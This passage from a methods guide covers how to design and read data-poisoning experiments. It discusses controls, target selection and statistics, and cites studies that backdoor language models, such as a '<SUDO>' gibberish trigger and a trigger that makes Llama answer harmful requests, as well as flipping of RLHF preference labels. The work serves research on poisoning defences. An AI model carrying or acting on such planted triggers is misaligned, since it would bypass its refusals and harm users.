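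The nine attacks combined three tasks with three forms of content: a fixed name, a full sentence, or any name from a category. The researchers trained all of the model's parameters, using 50 or 100 poisoned examples, two random seeds and two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. This gave 72 poisoned models, and they also trained 24 matched clean models. The table shows the number of successful attacks.

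| Learning rate | 50 examples, first seed | 100 examples, first seed | 50 examples, second seed | 100 examples, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 0.00001 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The criterion applied to the first seed with 100 examples, so the researchers could not choose a more favorable result from the table. The experiment passed, with five attacks succeeding on two tasks with all three forms of content. However, the threshold was modest, and the researchers had already run a pilot at the higher learning rate in which two of seven attacks succeeded. The criterion also set no limit on spillover, so an attack that changed every task could have passed.

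All 16 successes occurred at the higher learning rate, and the same attacks with the same poison failed at the lower rate. The pairs are not perfectly matched, because the researchers had trained 18 of the lower-rate models earlier without setting a seed, but a difference of 16 to 0 is too large for that to explain.

The training method also mattered in *PoisonForge*. The average attack success rate on three models was 43.1% with LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, and 4.7% when the researchers trained every parameter.

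A failed attack can still change a model's predictions. For the first 18 models at the lower rate, the researchers ranked 141 tasks by how much the fine-tuned model's next-token predictions differed from the original model's. The target task ranked higher in the poisoned model than in its matched clean model in 17 of 18 comparisons. Both models were trained on the task, so the difference comes from the planted responses. This ranking is a graded measure, like the cosine in gradient matching, and can detect an effect that a 60% threshold misses.

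The researchers also checked whether the poisoned responses contained the planted content, and found that this did not predict the ASR. In the attacks with a fixed name, every poisoned response contained the name, yet none of these attacks succeeded at the lower learning rate. The attack that gained the most from doubling the budget was missing its sentence from 6% of the responses. But the share of responses with the planted content ranged only from 94% to 100% in these two groups, and no model at that learning rate had an ASR above 28%. With so little variation in either measure, the result shows only that having the planted content in every poisoned response is not enough for an attack to succeed.

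### The same text with and without the trigger

For backdoors, the experimenter can run a control without training a second model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tried to make the models write gibberish after the trigger `<SUDO>`.

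Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A human reader would notice the gibberish at once, but no one labels pretraining data, so the distinction between clean and flipped labels doesn't apply here either.

Souly and colleagues inserted 100, 250 or 500 such documents. They trained all four model sizes on the standard amount of data for their size, and the two smaller ones also on half and double that amount. They trained each of the 24 configurations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. They held the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying the amount of clean data, to separate the effect of that number from the effect of the percentage of training data that was poisoned.

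Souly and colleagues gave each model ordinary text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the generated tokens are. A model that chose each token from 50 equally likely ones would have a perplexity of 50. The researchers measured how much the trigger increased perplexity and counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack.

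With 250 poisoned documents, every model size ended with an increase above 200. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably at any size. Within this range, the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data.

Comparing the same model on the same text with and without the trigger rules out general damage, because a model that always wrote gibberish would not write more of it when the trigger was added. An unpoisoned baseline is still needed, because an unusual string might also disrupt a model that was never poisoned.

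In Anthropic's charts for the 600-million-parameter models, perplexity with the trigger started at about 200 to 350, while perplexity without it stayed between 25 and 50. The models had seen hardly any poisoned documents by then. The gap then shrank, and it grew again only after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents. By the threshold of 50, the initial gap would have counted as a successful attack before the backdoor existed.

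All 72 models were trained on poisoned documents, but those with 100 can largely serve as the missing unpoisoned control. Their training data contained the trigger 100 times, and their perplexity never climbed afterwards. The trigger by itself therefore can't explain the gibberish that the models with 250 and 500 documents produced at the end of training.

### A trigger that is almost right

Souly and colleagues also ran a near-trigger test, in which they gave the model a string similar to the trigger. This is a stricter form of the wrong-key test by Chen, Liu and colleagues, because a similar string is more likely to set off a rule that is too broad, such as writing gibberish after any odd word in angle brackets.

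They first used this test on a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Instead of pretraining from scratch, they took a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. They then measured three shares:

- outputs with the trigger that switch language, which is the ASR;
- outputs without the trigger that stay in English, the clean accuracy;
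- outputs with the near-trigger that stay in English, the near-trigger accuracy.

The attack success rate approached 100% while the other two metrics did not fall, so the models had learned to respond to the trigger itself and not to anything that looked like it.

In the second use, on fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests that included a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high across different amounts of clean data. The training data helped, because for every harmful request with the trigger, it included one without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The model was therefore trained directly to refuse when the trigger was absent but not when a near-trigger was present, so the near-trigger result is more informative.

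### Flipped preferences

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who works as an annotator and can change only the label marking which of two answers is better, not the prompt or the answers. This attack is the closest match to label flipping in image classification.

In one common method, developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $z$ is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,z))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights $w$. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in pair $i$, and $\theta_i$ the share of annotators who prefer the first. At the end of training, the weights satisfy

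$$\sum_i \sigma(w\cdot d_i)\, d_i = \sum_i \theta_i\, d_i.$$

The labels affect training only through the sum on the right, so any other set of labels with the same sum trains the same reward model. Koh and colleagues used this principle for poisoned emails.

Suppose three answer pairs have feature differences $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and annotators preferred the first answer in each. The differences for pairs whose first answer is labeled as preferred sum to $(2,2)$. Flipping the first two labels changes this sum to $(1,1)$, and so does flipping only the third, so the attacker gets the same reward model with one flip instead of two. Kusaka and colleagues turned this into a method that takes any existing attack and looks for a smaller set of flips.

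The experiment tested the method on RLHFPoison, an earlier attack that flips preference labels to make a model write longer answers. One arm kept the original labels, one had 5% of the labels flipped by RLHFPoison, and one used the smaller set of flips. The outcome is the percentage by which answers are longer than the unpoisoned model's, so it already accounts for the baseline. The last column gives the calculated effect of RLHFPoison with the smaller number of flips, assuming its effect is proportional to that number.

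| Data and model | RLHFPoison | Cheaper set | Fewer flips | RLHFPoison, scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% | 13.4% | 38% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29% | 29% | 10.6% | 26% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 25% | 37% | 8.2% | 23% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% | 30.4% | 38% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 108% | 87% | 29.8% | 76% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 163% | 127% | 20.0% | 130% |

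Both attacks made the answers longer in every row, so flipping preferences clearly works. The advantage of the smaller set is less clear, since it beat the scaled-down figure in four rows and fell short in two, with standard errors of up to 55 points. The theory assumes fixed features, but here the whole language model was being trained. Running RLHFPoison at the lower flip rate would show whether choosing the labels carefully gained anything over flipping fewer of them.

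Kusaka and colleagues flipped labels at random in their tests on synthetic data, but they treated this as another attack to reproduce with fewer flips, not as a control for answer length. Random flips in the language-model experiment would probably have lengthened answers very little. If 5% of labels flip at random, each pair's average preference moves 10% closer to an even split, which weakens whatever the annotators preferred. If they already preferred longer answers, random flips should make the model's answers slightly shorter. A more demanding control would flip the same number of labels at random among pairs in which the longer answer had lost, since every such flip rewards length.

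An attacker can also poison preferences without obviously wrong labels. *DPOison-VL* (2026), for example, keeps the poisoned preferences plausible. In principle, an attacker who wants longer answers could add many comparisons in which the longer answer really was better. Every label would be correct, but each pair would add a feature difference that shifts the reward model towards length.

When an attack selects honest comparisons by length, a true-label control would repeat the attack, as with clean-label images. The informative control is a random set of the same number of honest comparisons, drawn from the same pool without regard to length. The experiment needs more than one random set, because results vary a lot between small poison sets. In *PoisonForge*, one attack on Gemma-2-9B had an average success rate of 63.7% over three draws of the data, with a standard deviation of 16 points,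 and the researchers suspect that the particular poisoned examples made the difference. With that much variation, a selected set could beat a single random set by 15 points by chance.

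## Choosing targets, repeating runs and reading all the arms together

The same attack with the same poison budget can succeed 47% of the time on one set of target photographs and 94% on another, because the first set is harder to attack. If the control arm is tested on different targets from the attack, a difference between their success rates may also come from the targets. The choice of targets, the number of runs and the way the arms are compared therefore affect the result as much as the controls themselves.

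### Easy and hard targets

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching against the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set. They tried to get each airplane misclassified as each of the nine other classes, which made 900 pairs of a target and an attacker's class. They used a 1% budget and repeated every attack eight times.

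The average ASR was 78.94%, but most pairs were far from that average. The attack succeeded all eight times in 528 pairs (58.67%). The ASR was below 40%, or at most three successes out of eight, in 157 pairs (17.44%). The other 215 pairs fell in between.

The attacker's class affected the attack's success, as did the photograph. In a larger test with 100 targets from each class, the average ASR for ships ranged from 67% to 93%, depending on the attacker's class.

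### Ergodic prediction accuracy

Xu and colleagues suspected that images a clean model learns early and reliably are hard to poison, while images it keeps changing its mind about are easy. They measured this with ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). An experimenter trains $M$ clean models from different random starts, tests each of them on the target after each of $N$ epochs, and counts how often the answer is right:

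$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[F_{m,n}(x^t) = y^t\big].$$

Here $F_{m,n}$ is model $m$ after epoch $n$, and $y^t$ is the target's true class. For example, if two models train for five epochs, and one classifies a dog image correctly after four epochs and the other after two, the image's EPA is 6/10, or 0.6. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 models and 40 epochs, so each EPA averages 4,000 predictions. The calculation uses no poisoned data.

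Three photographs of cars show the pattern. Each rate covers 72 attacks, eight for each of the nine wrong classes.

| Car | EPA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always classified correctly | 0.9988 | 22.22% |
| Often misclassified | 0.6775 | 90.28% |
| Almost never classified correctly | 0.0275 | 98.61% |

Xu and colleagues then took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each class, and ran 72,000 attacks on them. For airplanes, the attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA ones.

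Clean models misclassify many low-EPA images, so part of the 93.83% success rate could be baseline, but at most about 11 points. A clean model gives each image one class, so it can match the attacker's class for at most one of the nine wrong classes. Poison must account for at least 82 points. For a single attacker's class, the baseline could be much higher. Xu and colleagues dropped 1,135 of their 9,000 pairs from a comparison of attacker's classes because a clean model already gave the class the attacker wanted.

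A model's confidence at the end of training is a poor substitute for EPA. In a test where the attack tried to make models classify airplanes as birds, clean models ended training with an average confidence above 99.8% in the true class for each of two groups of images. The attack success rate was 46.8% for the group with an average EPA of 0.996, but 90.5% for the group with an average EPA of 0.925.

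EPA separates the easiest targets from the hardest well, but it predicts much less about those in between. For 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between EPA and the ASR of gradient matching was −0.144, so EPA explained about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, an attack that surrounds the target's features with those of the poisons, the correlation was −0.511, or about 26% of the variation. EPA failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. In one test, gradient matching succeeded 65.6% of the time on high-EPA images and 25.0% on low-EPA ones, the reverse of the expected order. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, which makes the predictions during training noisy.

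EPA also takes no account of which class the attacker wants. For that, Xu and colleagues defined the poisoning distance, the smallest single training step that makes a clean model give the target the attacker's class:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : F(x^t,\, \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{adv}}) = y^{\text{adv}}\}.$$

A mislabelled copy of the target would cause this step on its own. For eight of the ten true classes, the distance was larger for the least successful attacker's class than for the most successful one.

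Adding more poison helps only a little when the target is hard to attack. On ten high-EPA images, raising the poison budget from 1% to 5% increased the ASR from 63.8% to 72.5%. On ten low-EPA images, a budget of 0.25% achieved an ASR of 97.5%.

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the ASR on the hardest targets, since an average over random targets hides the cases in which an attack fails. That measure fits an attacker who needs one particular photograph misclassified. A spammer who needs to get only one of a thousand emails through can pick the easy ones, so the rate on easy targets is closer to the real threat. A histogram like the one for the 900 pairs covers both cases and requires no extra runs.

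### Class pairs

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) had already found large differences between targets. They built clean-label poison by simulating a few steps of the victim's training and adjusting the pixels to lower the attacker's loss after those steps. Previous papers had mostly tested two class pairs, frogs against airplanes and dogs against birds, so Huang and colleagues tested all 100 combinations of poison class and target class. To make this feasible, they cut the training set to 5,000 images and poisoned 10% of it. They tested five targets per combination, with two training runs per target.

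Attacks succeeded for every pair of classes, and the two usual pairs were about average. Trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest. Ten of the 100 combinations pair a class with itself, so a correct classification counts as a success, and an overall average should leave them out.

The ranking of classes is less reliable than it looks. Huang and colleagues always attacked the first five test images of a class, so five unusually hard trucks could make the whole class look hard. When they attacked 20 different airplanes with poisoned frogs, success varied so much that they concluded the particular image matters more than the pair of classes.

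### The same attacks in other set-ups

The unified benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues showed how much the rest of the set-up matters. They first reproduced four attacks under conditions close to the original papers, then changed one condition at a time and ran 100 trials of each, choosing the target and classes at random for every trial. Convex polytope, a relative of feature collision, surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons. The hidden-trigger backdoor makes poisons whose features resemble those of an image with the trigger. All figures are success rates in percent.

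| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Common optimiser, images cropped and mirrored | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Features learned from a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
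| Network unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

Convex polytope on ResNet-18 and the clean-label backdoor against an unknown network match their original rates because their original set-ups already included those changes. Nearly every other change lowered success, often to near zero, and the ranking of the attacks changed from row to row. Feature collision had the highest rate in its own set-up and one of the lowest in most others.

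The benchmark's evidence that the choice of class pair matters is weaker than its wording suggests. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success rates change "dramatically" when the pairs are random. In their appendix, feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on the pair from the original paper and 92% on random pairs, while convex polytope succeeded 83% and 88% of the time. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, so the 12-point gap is probably real, but the 5-point gap could be due to chance.

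A common test limited changes to each pixel to 8 colour levels and used the same randomly drawn targets for every attack. Gradient matching had a 45% success rate on ResNet-18 in that test, half the 90% reported in *Witches' Brew*, which allowed 16 levels and used ten targets.

### More targets or more runs

Repeating a run on the same target adds little information about other targets, because the repeated runs mostly give the same result. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues averaged results over ten random targets with eight victim models each, for a total of 80 runs. One of their success rates was 32.5%, with a standard error of 12.27 points. If the 80 runs had been independent, the standard error would have been $\sqrt{0.325 \times 0.675 / 80}$, or 5.2 points.

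For $n$ targets with $m$ runs each, the standard error of a rate $p$ is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)},$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly runs on the same target agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). The figures above imply a $\rho$ of about 0.64, which makes the 80 runs worth about 15 independent ones. Eighty targets with one run each would have brought the standard error down to about 5 points. They would also have cost more, because each new target needs its own poison.

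Some repetition is still necessary, because a single run can give a misleading result for a target near the boundary. Huang and colleagues trained 72 models at each of three poison budgets, all targeting the same bird. With no poison, every model classified the bird correctly, and 5% poison fooled every model. With 0.5%, the outcome depended on the random seed, which fixes a model's starting parameters and the order of its training images. Rebuilding the poison mattered much less. They made the poison for that bird six times and trained 300 models on each version, and the six sets of results overlapped almost perfectly. This suggests making the poison once per target and using the remaining computing time for new targets and a few seeds each, although the evidence comes from one bird.

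*Witches' Brew* reports one result as 100% with a standard error of 0.00, because the attack succeeded on all ten targets in every run. An attack with a true success rate of 74% would still succeed on all ten targets about one time in twenty. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid this false precision by computing the standard error as if the rate were 50% whenever there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. For 100 trials, that gives a standard error of 5 percentage points.

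### The arms side by side

The table lists the arms of a full experiment and the kinds of attack for which each is informative. "Repeats" means the arm would train on the same data as another arm.

| Arm | Training data | Label flipping | Clean-label poisoning | Classic backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | no poison | yes | yes | yes, with the trigger on the test inputs |
| Full attack | the attacker's poison | reference | reference | reference |
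| True-label | inserted inputs with correct labels | yes, if the attacker adds examples; otherwise repeats clean data | no, repeats the attack | yes |
| Label-only | attacker's labels on unaltered inputs | no, repeats the attack | no, repeats clean data | yes |
| Shuffled-label | the same number of wrong labels on random examples | yes, if the attacker chose the examples | no, adds wrong labels that the attack doesn't have | yes |
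| Mismatched target | poison built for another target | yes, if the attacker chose flips for one target | yes | no single target, so change the trigger instead |
| Same-size noise | random pixel changes in place of the attacker's | no, the inputs don't change | yes | yes, if the attacker optimised the changes |

A clean-label backdoor follows the clean-label column for the two label arms and the shuffle, and the backdoor column for the trigger.

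Each class should also have the same number of examples in every arm, or the model may predict a class more often just because it has become more common. For a classic backdoor, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, copied images from other classes, added the trigger, and used the copies to replace the same number of genuine images in the attacker's class. The originals stayed in their own classes, so every class kept its size.

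That design would distort the results of a label-only arm. Without the trigger, each copied photograph would appear twice in the training set, once with its true label and once with the attacker's. These conflicting labels would make the wrong labels look less effective than they do when the attacker relabels the original image. Truong and colleagues did not run such an arm, but anyone who adds one to their design should remove the originals in both poisoned arms.

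### A worked experiment

The numbers in this experiment are invented. An attacker wants 100 test dogs classified as "cat" and attacks them one at a time. For each target, the attacker finds the 500 training dogs that resemble it most, relabels them "cat", and slightly changes their pixels to bring their gradients closer to the gradient that would make the model misclassify the target. Because the attack changes both labels and pixels, the label-only and shuffled-label arms both make sense. The experimenter trains one model per target in each arm.

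| Arm | Training data | Dogs classified as "cat", out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 500 chosen dogs, altered, labelled "cat" | 80 |
| Label-only | the same 500 dogs, unaltered, labelled "cat" | 74 |
| Shuffled-label | 500 random dogs, unaltered, labelled "cat" | 12 |
| Clean data | no poison | 6 |

Each arm differs from the next in one respect, so the difference between their results measures the effect of that one change. Of the full 74-point effect, altering the pixels accounts for 6 points, choosing which dogs to relabel accounts for 62, and mislabelling any 500 dogs accounts for 6.

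To see which of these differences could be chance, the experimenter computes a 95% interval. If the arms are independent, the interval for the difference between two rates is

$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n}}.$$

For the full attack and the label-only arm, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(0.16 + 0.1924)/100}$, or 0.059, so the interval for the difference is 6 ± 12 points. The altered pixels may have helped by as much as 18 points or hurt by as much as 6. With independent arms, it would take almost 380 targets for the interval around a 6-point gap like this one to exclude zero.

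Choosing the right dogs has an effect of 62 ± 11 points, far too large to be chance. The prediction depends on the link between the images and their wrong labels, as the attacker claims.

Now suppose that the shuffled-label arm had scored 70 instead of 12, and every other number had stayed the same.

| Difference between arms | What it measures | Shuffled arm at 12 | Shuffled arm at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
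| Full attack minus label-only | altered pixels | 6 ± 12 | 6 ± 12 |
| Label-only minus shuffled | choice of dogs | 62 ± 11 | 4 ± 12 |
| Shuffled minus clean | wrong labels on any dogs | 6 ± 8 | 64 ± 10 |

The attack still has an ASR of 80% against a baseline of 6%. A paper that reported only those two figures would look the same in both cases, but the correct interpretation is now the opposite. Labelling 500 random dogs as "cat" produces nearly all of the increase, and the attacker's careful selection adds an estimated 4 points, with zero well inside the interval. The attack succeeds by making the model worse at recognising dogs.

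If the 100 targets are typical, the difference would also show in clean accuracy. A model that labels 70% of dogs "cat" instead of 6% makes about 640 more errors on the 1,000 test dogs, which lowers overall accuracy by 6.4 points. In the shuffled arm, where the flips are random and 12% of dogs would be labeled "cat", overall accuracy would fall by about 0.6 points.

Even the first result doesn't settle whether the poison is specific to one dog. That still needs a mismatched-target arm.

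### The same targets in every arm

The ±12 interval assumes that the two arms are independent, as if each had its own 100 dogs. If both arms attack the same dogs, the experimenter can compare them dog by dog. The difference in the number of successes then comes only from the dogs where one arm's attack succeeds and the other's fails.

Let $b$ be the number of dogs that the full attack alone fools and $c$ the number that the label-only arm alone fools. The gap is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

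$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Scores of 80 and 74 imply that $b-c$ is 6, but they don't determine $b+c$. The last column gives the p-value from an exact test, which is the chance that a fair coin would split the disagreements at least this unevenly.

| Fooled by full attack alone | Fooled by label-only alone | Gap and 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 15 | 6 ± 11.7 | 0.41 |
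| 10 | 4 | 6 ± 7.2 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 ± 5.4 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 ± 4.7 | 0.03 |

The top row shows roughly what independent arms would produce. Real targets should be nearer the bottom, because almost any attack succeeds on many photographs and nearly all attacks fail on others, as the 900 pairs show. This variation makes an average ASR uncertain, but it cancels when both arms use the same photographs. In the third row, the interval just excludes zero, but the exact test's p-value is above 0.05. The exact test is safer to rely on when the two arms' results differ on so few targets.

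Using the same random seeds in both arms also removes some noise, because matching models begin with the same parameters and see the images in the same order. The benefit is probably smaller, because two models that start out identical diverge once they train on different data.

Alparslan compared his wrong-label and true-label arms in this way, target by target. He made 16,280 predictions with each model, but targets from one dataset share most of their context, so he did not treat the predictions as independent. Instead, he averaged the results within each of the 30 datasets and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the 30 differences tend to go in one direction and gives larger differences more weight. The wrong labels flipped significantly more predictions than the true labels for both models at every budget (p < 0.001).

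A paired test needs enough pairs to be able to reach significance. In another of his comparisons, only five datasets still had targets that resisted four or five copies. With five pairs that all differ in the same direction, the test gives its smallest possible p-value, 2/32 or 0.0625, so no result could have been significant. Adding more targets from those five datasets would not have lowered that minimum.

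Other studies could pair their data but don't. *Phantom Transfer* tested defences on the same 16 combinations of four models and four attack subjects. The mean ASR was 0.557 in the control condition and 0.477 with a filter that used a language model as judge. The published means and variances treat the conditions as separate samples and give a difference of 0.08 ± 0.15, so the filter may have had no effect. The 16 paired differences might give a clear answer, but a reader can't recover them from a table of averages. Truong and colleagues tried every combination of trigger, network and attacker's class, 180 runs in total, but drew a new random split of the data for each run. A difference between two triggers in their results therefore includes the difference between splits.

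### Fixing the targets first

An experimenter who chooses targets after seeing the results can report almost any attack success rate (ASR). Of the 900 pairs that Xu and colleagues tested, 528 had an ASR of 100% and 157 had an ASR below 40%, so an experimenter could report either group without changing the attack.

Selection also distorts the comparison between arms. Suppose the experimenter in the invented example drops the 20 dogs that the full attack failed to fool, calling them "unsuitable". The full attack now scores 80 out of 80. If 7 dogs were fooled only by the full attack and 1 only by the label-only arm, the label-only arm now scores 73 out of 80, or 91%, and the gap has grown from 6 to 9 points. If those counts were 21 and 15, the label-only arm scores 59 out of 80, and the gap is 26 points. The altered pixels are no more effective than before. The gap grew because the experimenter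 removed every dog that only the label-only arm had fooled.

Filters that use only clean models don't have this problem, as long as they apply to every arm. Alparslan's filter, for example, uses only predictions made without an attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues drew their targets with a fixed random seed, and Huang and colleagues took the first images of each class. Anyone can check afterwards that a researcher followed such a rule.

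EPA can help in choosing the list of targets, because it too can be measured without poisoning any data. If all 100 dogs were easy targets, the full attack, the label-only arm and perhaps even the shuffled arm might each succeed on 95 of them, and the experimenter could not tell the arms apart. If all were very hard, every arm might score near zero. A list with fixed shares of high-, middle- and low-EPA targets leaves room for the arms to differ and lets the experimenter report each group separately. On a dataset such as TinyImageNet, where EPA failed to predict success, a plain random draw is safer.

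Experimenters need to fix their comparisons in advance, as well as their targets. Seven arms can be paired in 21 ways, and with a threshold of 0.05, about one of those comparisons would look significant by chance even if no arm had any effect. Alparslan grouped his 25 tests by research question and corrected for the number of tests within each group. One result, on how much weight two copies receive inside TabPFN, had a p-value of 0.022 under that rule and 0.066 when he corrected across all 25 tests. He reported both, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice. The language-model study dealt with a similar problem by setting its success threshold before the runs. In the worked example, the experimenter would name three comparisons beforehand, one for each row of the table of differences, and leave any other findings to be tested in the next experiment.
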